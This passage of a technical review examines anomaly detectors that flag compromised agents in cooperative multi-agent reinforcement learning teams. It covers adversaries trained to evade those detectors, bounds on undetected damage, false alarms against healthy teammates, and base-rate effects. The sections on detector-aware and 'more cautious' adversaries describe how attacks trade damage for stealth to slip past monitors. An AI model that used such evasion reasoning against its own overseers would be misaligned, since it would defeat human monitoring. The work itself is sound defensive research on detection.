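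The performance of Murimi's detector for traffic lights, which compares the agents' behaviour with one another, also depends on the type of attack. In the grid of 100 junctions, its average AUC was 0.905 when compromised lights stayed on one phase, but 0.541 when the attack added random noise to their sensor readings instead.

### Flat forecasts and missing information

Random actions are anything but subtle, so their low AUCs in Tag and World Comm need a different explanation. When a categorical forecast is uniform, every action scores 0. A wide Gaussian forecast has a similar effect. Take one action dimension that runs from −1 to 1, with a forecast centred on 0 and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A uniformly random action has a mean square of 1/3, so its average score is

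$$-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1/3}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{1}{6\sigma^2}.$$

The average score is −4.2 when $\sigma = 0.2$, far below the −0.5 of a healthy target. When $\sigma = 0.58$, the average is the same as a healthy target's. CUSUM detects shifts in the average score, so it has nothing to detect in this second case.

The same wide forecast can still expose a trained adversary. If the adversary always pushes at full force, the score in each dimension is −1.5 at every step. With five independent dimensions, the total is −7.5 instead of the healthy −2.5, a shift of more than three standard deviations per step. This may be why the AUC in World Comm was 0.995 for the action attack but only 0.677 for random actions.

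Forecasts become wide when the observer lacks information that the target uses to choose its actions. World Comm may be an extreme case. The leader was apparently the victim in these tests, since the forecasts cover nine action dimensions and only the leader's actions have nine. When the leader directs the team towards an agent that only the leader can see, a teammate may be unable to tell that order from a random one.

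Kazari and colleagues suggest instead that the AUCs are low because the victim's normal policy closely resembles the attack. That is plausible for small nudges. When the attack consists of random actions, the victim's normal policy may be orderly and only look random to an observer with a limited view. A better network would not help if the observer never receives the missing information.

### Adversaries trained against the detector

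Kazari and colleagues also tested adversaries trained with knowledge of the detector. The 2025 results include a bolder and a more cautious version of the adversary for each environment.

| Environment | Version | Reward, attacked | Damage | Gaussian AUC | Categorical AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | Bolder | −96.9 | 89% | 0.929 | 0.818 |
| Multiwalker | More cautious | −89.6 | 81% | 0.954 | 0.788 |
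| Tag | Bolder | 65.1 | 99% | 0.988 | 0.964 |
| Tag | More cautious | 69.2 | 88% | 0.968 | 0.944 |
| World Comm | Bolder | 27.8 | 90% | 0.992 | 0.754 |
| World Comm | More cautious | 30.1 | 69% | 0.912 | 0.707 |
| Pistonball | Bolder | 95.5 | 91% | 0.907 | 0.711 |
| Pistonball | More cautious | 139.3 | 61% | 0.876 | 0.658 |

The Gaussian detector beat the categorical one in all eight cases, although these adversaries were trained against the Gaussian detector. The more cautious adversaries always did less damage, and in three environments they were also harder to detect. In Multiwalker, the more cautious version was slightly easier to detect.

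In Pistonball, the bolder attack did 91% as much damage as the action attack. Even with an AUC of 0.907, the detector would catch only about a third of these attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, assuming the same normal distributions as before. Slack matters here too, since raising it from 0 to 0.4 lowered the AUC for the more cautious Pistonball attack from 0.92 to 0.67.

The Gaussian detector usually took about as long to catch these attacks as to catch the action attack, though the average detection time covers only the episodes where it succeeded.

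Random actions were harder to detect than the more cautious detector-aware adversary in both Tag and World Comm, and did about as much damage. In Tag, they lowered the reward slightly more (to 68.1, against 69.2) and had a much lower AUC (0.843 against 0.968). In World Comm, the damage was almost equal, but the AUC was 0.677 for random actions and 0.912 for the cautious adversary. Testing only against adversaries trained to evade the detector would therefore have overstated its reliability.

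In 2023, Kazari and colleagues measured the trade-off between damage and detection for the categorical detector. They trained a range of detector-aware adversaries and compared team performance with the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. In both StarCraft battles and in Tag, adversaries that were harder to detect did less damage to the team's performance.

Level-Based Foraging was the exception. One adversary did as much damage as the action attack, but its detection rate was only about 0.2. The action attack was easy to detect in the same environment, with an AUC of 0.979, but its adversary was trained only to do damage, not to look normal. Other policies may do the same harm and be much harder to detect, even when the AUC against the action attack is high.

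### Small changes that do great harm

Kazari and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the Foraging result. The agents' observations may be too weakly related for one agent to predict another's actions, or the task may require such specific cooperation that a small change in the victim's policy causes a large loss. They do not test which is right. One test would be to train a second predictor that also receives the target's observations. If detection improved greatly, missing information would be the main cause.

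The second explanation is plausible because some food in Foraging needs several agents to load it at once. A victim that walks to the food as usual but tries to load it one step too late could waste the whole group's effort, even though each of its actions would be common in clean episodes.

*Position* (2026), a paper about how trained teams coordinate after deployment, contains a game in which one changed choice is very costly. $N$ agents each choose one of $N$ lanes. A lane with one agent earns the team 1 point, and a lane with several agents costs it $c$ points for each of them. The best result is $N$ points, with every agent in its own lane. If one agent moves into an occupied lane, the reward falls to

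$$N - 2 - 2c.$$

With five agents and $c = 1$, this single change reduces the reward from 5 to 1. Suppose that in normal play the target and a teammate take one each of lanes 4 and 5, and that an observer predicts each lane for the target with probability 0.5. An adversary that knows the teammate's choice can send the target into the same lane every time. Both lanes are equally likely under the forecast, so the target's normality score is always 0. A detector that scores each teammate separately misses this attack because the harm comes from the combination of two actions.

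### The bound on undetected damage

Kazari and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on the damage an attack can do without being detected, for the categorical detector. They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if, for every observer and at every step, the expected windowed score stays at or above the threshold:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_t] \ge \beta.$$

Finding the most harmful attack of this kind is intractable, so they replace the condition with a weaker one. Only the discounted average of the single-step scores has to stay above the threshold:

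$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}z_t\right] \ge \beta.$$

Every attack that meets the original condition also meets the weaker one. To see why, divide the first $T$ steps into full windows, with any leftover steps at the start. Each part has an expected average of at least $\beta$, so the average over all $T$ steps, $S_T$, does too. The discounted average is a weighted average of these running averages:

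$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}z_t = \sum_{T=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)^2\gamma^{T-1}T\,S_T.$$

The weights on the right add up to 1, so the discounted average also has an expected value of at least $\beta$. The weaker condition therefore allows every expectedly undetectable attack and possibly others. A defender who finds the most harmful attack that meets the weaker condition knows that no expectedly undetectable attack can do more damage.

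The weaker condition can allow attacks that the detector would catch easily. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of −0.75, a victim that scores 0 for 100 steps and −2 from then on has a discounted average of $-2 \times 0.99^{100}$, or about −0.73, which meets the condition. A detector that averages scores over a ten-step window would reach −2 ten steps into the attack, well below the threshold. The bound remains valid but may be much higher than the damage that expectedly undetectable attacks can do.

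A more serious limitation is that the bound applies to the average score, not the chance of an alarm, and a single score below the threshold triggers an alarm. Suppose the threshold is −0.7 and an attack produces a windowed score with a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The attack counts as expectedly undetectable, but if the scores are normally distributed, each step has a 31% chance of an alarm.

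An attack can also fall outside the bound and still avoid detection in most episodes. Suppose its windowed score is −10 in one episode out of ten and −0.4 in the other nine. Its average is −1.36, so the bound doesn't cover it, yet it causes no alarm in 90% of episodes. An operator therefore can't use this bound to work out how much damage an attack can do with, say, a 5% chance of detection.

The guarantee also requires the exact optimum of the weaker problem. Kazari and colleagues estimate this optimum with a trained adversary and write that training will converge to an optimal solution if the learning algorithm is good enough. However, they rely on theory from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019), in which Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum for policies represented by neural networks.

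The size of this neighbourhood depends partly on how closely the network can represent the best policy. The theorem multiplies this approximation error by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The size also depends on how far the learning algorithm falls short of the best policy the network could represent, which is hard to measure without knowing that policy.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated the difference with an agent that had to reach a goal with a 99% probability of avoiding an unsafe bridge. When they solved each optimisation step exactly, the gap to the optimum effectively disappeared. When they used an ordinary learning step instead, the gap shrank more slowly, and the theory predicts only that it will come close to zero. When they used a very coarse representation of the policy, the agent failed to learn the task.

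An adversary whose training falls short does less damage than the best possible one. Suppose a trained adversary that meets the weaker condition makes the team lose 30 points, while the best possible one would make it lose 50. A defender who treats 30 as the limit would underestimate the possible damage by 20 points. The trained adversary shows only that at least 30 points of damage are possible under the weaker condition.

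### Harm when every agent acts normally

Some failures involve no victim. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one in which each agent takes the action it values most but the agents' choices are incompatible. For example, two healthy robots might both give way at a doorway, so that neither goes through. If such failures occur in the clean episodes used for training, the predictor learns them as normal behaviour.

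Gross and colleagues look for these failures before deployment by comparing the agents' own estimates of future reward. In one example, one agent estimates a reward of up to 100 from a situation and another estimates at most 20. Because the agents share one reward, the disagreement suggests they may not coordinate well. In most configurations tested across four environments, choosing starting situations with large disagreements exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search. The method needs access to every agent's value estimates and checks only the start of an episode, so it complements the anomaly score.

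A team could also monitor its reward directly, since harmful behaviour of any kind should eventually lower it. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with a two-agent team that was still learning. Halfway through training, they changed either the colours of the landmarks or the goal that earned a reward, and ran each experiment three times. A statistical test on the raw episode rewards missed the change in two of the three runs in each experiment. Smoothing the rewards first cut the average detection delay to 104 episodes or fewer, but caused about 300 false alarms before the change. Their proposed method reduced the false alarms to about 10 and took around 250 episodes to react.

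These experiments tested changes to the task, not attacks, and a team that has finished training might have steadier rewards. Even so, a delay of hundreds of episodes is far too long for a detector that must act within one episode. Reward also does little to identify the responsible agent. When Murimi ranked the traffic lights by their total reward, the AUC was 0.500 under every attack, no better than chance.

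## False alarms against healthy teammates

A low score means a teammate's actions differ from those the predictor learned from clean episodes. The teammate may be under hostile control, but it may also have a new policy, be in a situation missing from the training data, or be reacting to an attack on another agent.

### Updated policies

Kazari and colleagues train their predictors after the team so that the predictors can treat the team's policies as fixed. That assumption fails if operators later retrain or replace a policy. Suppose a Stalker used to fire at the nearest enemy, and its teammates' predictors give that action a probability of 0.95. Its new policy fires at the weakest enemy, which the predictors give a probability of 0.02. Each such step scores log(0.02/0.95), or −3.86. If the two policies differ in one step out of ten and the other steps average −0.35, the overall average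 is −0.70. That is below the threshold of −0.66 in the earlier example with a 100-step window, so the observers would probably flag the Stalker even if its new policy wins more battles.

The Gaussian detector can also flag a teammate for becoming more consistent. If further training halves the variance of a Multiwalker robot's actions around the forecast, its average score rises from −2 to −1, an increase of 0.71 standard deviations. With a slack of 0.5, the upper CUSUM total grows by about 0.21 per step and passes a threshold of 5 after about 25 steps.

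An update to one agent can affect every predictor in the team. In a team of five where every agent observes every other, four of the 20 predictors predict the updated agent's actions and are directly out of date. Another four belong to the updated agent, whose new policy changes what it observes. The remaining twelve involve only unchanged agents, but those agents may respond differently to their updated teammate.

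Engineers can check which predictors still work by running the new team through clean episodes and scoring it with the old predictors. They then retrain the predictors for every pair whose scores have shifted and recalibrate all the thresholds on fresh clean episodes. One batch of episodes can serve every pair, because each episode contains all the observers' histories and all the targets' actions. The recordings should come from a simulator or from agents with verified software, because if an adversary already controls an agent during the recording, the new predictors will learn the attack as normal behaviour.

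Responding to a real attack can also cause false alarms. Kazari and colleagues suggest that healthy agents could adjust their policies after an alarm. The predictors would then all be out of date, so one correct alarm could lead to a series of false ones. To avoid this, engineers would need a second set of predictors and thresholds, fitted to the team's behavior under the adjusted policies.

### Unfamiliar situations

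The environment can change while the policies stay the same. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022) identifies such changes, known as non-stationarity, as a crucial area for future research. A drone team trained in calm weather might correct its course far more often in strong wind. These corrections would be healthy, but a predictor trained only on calm flights would give them a low probability.

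Even familiar situations can cause more false alarms if they become more common. Gross and colleagues tested a team of four in cooperative navigation and counted the worst 5% of episodes from random starting positions as failures. When a genetic search chose the starting positions, the same team failed in 27% of episodes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10.5% of episodes with difficult starts and 0.5% of the others. If 5% of starts are difficult, its false positive rate is 1%. If 27% are difficult, the rate rises to 3.2%, even though the policies and predictors haven't changed.

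Engineers need to recheck the false positive rate whenever the team moves to a new site, gets new equipment or takes on a different mix of tasks. If the rate has risen only because difficult starting conditions are more common, recalibrating the thresholds may be enough. If the team faces new situations, the predictors need training examples of them. The policies may need retraining too, because a team can behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

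### Reacting to an attack on someone else

An attack on one agent changes the situation for its teammates. Guo and colleagues describe replays in which the traitor hides behind the team while the others attack as normal. They write that this behaviour "affects the decision of its teammates", who lose the battle. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, a QMIX team without a traitor lost an average of 0.84 of its five units and killed 4.94 of the five enemies. With a traitor, it lost 4.97 units and killed 1.34 enemies. Late in these battles, the few surviving teammates faced most of the enemy army, which would rarely happen in clean episodes.

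Guo and colleagues also point out that ten trained Marines can beat eleven enemy Marines almost every time. Yet a team of eleven that included a traitor won almost none of its battles against eleven enemies. The traitor therefore seems to do more harm than an absent teammate. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the ten Marines had trained as a team of ten, while the others had learned to rely on an eleventh member. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how far the healthy Marines' actions departed from normal, so the replays are only suggestive.

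Some attacks deliberately provoke such reactions. The attack that Lischke and colleagues used chooses the compromised agent's actions to maximise

$$\sum_t D_{KL}\Big(p(a^{-m}_t \mid a^m_t, s_t)\,\Big\|\,p(a^{-m}_t \mid a^{*m}_t, s_t)\Big).$$

Here $m$ is the compromised agent, $-m$ denotes all the other agents, $a^m_t$ is the action $m$ would normally take, and $a^{*m}_t$ is the adversary's replacement. The sum is large when the replacement makes the healthy agents behave very differently. Their reactions help a central monitor that flags the team as a whole to detect the attack, but in a decentralized detector they can lead observers to flag the wrong agent.

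The predictor's inputs also become unfamiliar. Suppose that A, B and C are the three predators in Tag, and that C usually blocks the prey's escape to the right. A's predictor then gives B a probability of 0.95 of moving left and 0.02 of moving right. An adversary takes over C and sends it away, so B moves right to close the gap. A can see that C has gone, but its predictor has no training examples of this arrangement and may still forecast a move to the left. If the forecast is unchanged, B scores −3.86 even though it responded correctly. If the predictor gave C's departure a probability of 0.1 and C's most likely action 0.8, C scores only −2.08, so B appears more suspicious than the compromised C. Because the predictor is recurrent, the unfamiliar observations can also distort its forecasts for several steps afterwards.

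It is unclear how often healthy teammates trigger false alarms. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a victim can disturb its teammates' observations, but their observation-based detector barely detected the disturbance. The observations may stay mostly familiar, or the detector may just be poor. Shefin and colleagues give more reason for concern, noting that a sensitive teammate can become unstable before the agent that disturbed it.

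### What the 2023 and 2025 tests count

Neither detection paper reports how often observers flag a healthy agent while another is under attack. Both define the false positive rate on episodes without an attack, and both draw their curves by varying the thresholds on the victim's score. Even in Kazari and colleagues' test with two victims, a false alarm about a third agent would not have counted against the detector. A detector that flagged every agent in every attacked episode and none in clean episodes would therefore have a perfect AUC.

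To measure how often observers flag healthy teammates, researchers could attack each agent in turn and record every agent flagged. They would set the thresholds on clean episodes beforehand and ignore alarms raised by the victim. The following table gives invented results for a team of three. Each figure is the share of episodes in which the observers flag the agent at least once.

| Agent under attack | A flagged | B flagged | C flagged |
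|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A | 96% | 22% | 4% |
| B | 9% | 97% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 35% | 95% |

The published evaluations correspond to one victim's detection rate and its false positive rate in the top row. In this example, both rates would look excellent for any of the three agents. But when C is attacked, the observers also flag B in 35% of episodes, so operators who removed every flagged agent would often be left with only A. A second table should record which agent the observers flag first, because operators may act on the first alarm.

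With 500 episodes per row, the margin of error for each entry is at most about four percentage points. Training the adversaries would take much longer than running the test. A team of ten would need ten adversaries, which means 200,000 training episodes if each is trained for 20,000, as in Kazari and colleagues' work. Random actions require no training, so a first version of the table could use them instead. Both papers link to their code, which should make the test easier to set up.

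If the table showed many wrong accusations, researchers could retrain the predictors on episodes in which an agent other than the target is under attack, so that they learn how a healthy target reacts to an attacked teammate. If the wrong accusations persisted, the observers would probably be missing information that the target uses. Retraining would require examples of attacks, though, and might not carry over to new kinds of attack.

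Results for a complete system show that detecting an attack doesn't fully protect the team. *From Pixels to Policies* (Dán, 2025) compares defences by the team's win rate under attack. An undefended MAPPO team won no games, the best robustly trained team won 35%, and a team that detected the attack and responded won 36%. An "oracle", which presumably knew who the victim was, won 75%. Dán doesn't explain the gap between 36% and 75% in the slides. Wrong accusations could account for part of it, but so could late or missed alarms.

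### When attacks are rare

Suppose one episode in 1,000 is under attack, the detector catches every attack, and its false positive rate is 1%. In 1,000 episodes, it raises one true alarm and about ten false ones (1% of 999), so only about 9% of its alarms are true. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of episodes under attack, $t$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate, the share of flagged episodes that are really under attack is

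$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The next table gives this share for a detector that catches every attack.

| Episodes under attack | True alarms, 1% false positive rate | True alarms, 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

For each attack, Kazari and colleagues compared 500 attacked episodes with 500 clean ones, as in the top row. A detector that seems highly reliable in such a test could still raise mostly false alarms in use.

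If one episode in 1,000 is under attack and operators want 90% of alarms to be true, the false positive rate must be about 0.011%. A test with 500 clean episodes is too small to confirm this. Even if the detector raised no false alarms in the test, its false positive rate could be as high as 0.6%, and then only about 14% of its alarms would be true. Engineers would need roughly 27,000 clean episodes without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is low enough.

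The formula counts any alarm in an attacked episode as true, even if it flags the wrong agent. When attacks are this rare, such mistakes add little to the total number of false alarms, but they happen when the team most needs its healthy members.

Episode length also affects the time between false alarms at a given false positive rate per episode. At a rate of 1%, false alarms come every 2,500 steps on average in Tag, where episodes last 25 steps, but the average can be as long as 15,000 steps in the StarCraft battle MMM. Dán instead limits false alarms by setting a minimum average time between them, which is often easier to apply in practice than a rate per episode.

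Operators could wait for alarms about the same agent in two consecutive episodes before acting. If false alarms were independent and attacks always lasted for both episodes, about 91% of these double alarms would be true in the one-in-1,000 example. However, an outdated predictor is likely to cause repeated false alarms, so this rule mainly filters out those caused by chance.

Checking whether the team also did badly has a similar weakness. Gross and colleagues sampled 25,000 episodes per environment without an adversary and counted an episode as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below the average. Trained teams failed in up to 5.6% of episodes. Suppose a team fails in 5% of clean episodes and in every attacked one. If failures and false alarms were unrelated, about two-thirds of the alarms in failed episodes would be true. But an unfamiliar situation can cause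 both failures and false alarms. If half of the false alarms came in failed episodes, only about one in six alarms in those episodes would be true.

### Signs in the logs

Engineers investigating an alarm need the score for every observer and target at every step, and the versions of the policies and predictors in use. The pattern of low scores can suggest a cause.

| Pattern of low scores | Likely cause | What to check |
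|---|---|---|
| One target, from the date of its update | Outdated predictors | The new policy's scores in clean simulated episodes |
| Whichever agents enter one recurring situation | Too few training examples of that situation | The same situation in a simulator, without an attack |
| All targets at once, for every observer | A change in the environment, or an attack that disrupts the whole team | Recent changes, and whose score fell first |
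| All targets, but for only one observer | Faulty or falsified inputs to that observer | Other observers' scores for the same targets |
| One target first, then its teammates | An attack or fault in the first target, followed by reactions | The first target's actions before the others' scores fell |

None of these signs is conclusive. An adversary could attack just after a policy update, and operators might blame the new policy for the low scores. An attack that falsifies every agent's observations could lower all the scores at once, just as bad weather might. The order in which scores fall can also mislead operators, because a healthy teammate may react sharply before the victim's own score has dropped far enough to raise an alarm.

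If the suspected agent recorded its observations, engineers can feed them to a trusted copy of its policy, as a central monitor could during operation. If B's recorded observations show the gap that C left, and the copy also moves right, then B was following its policy and A's predictor was wrong. If the policy chooses actions at random, engineers would have to compare many actions with the copy's probabilities. This check can't expose falsified observations, so they would also need to compare B's record with what its teammates saw at the time.
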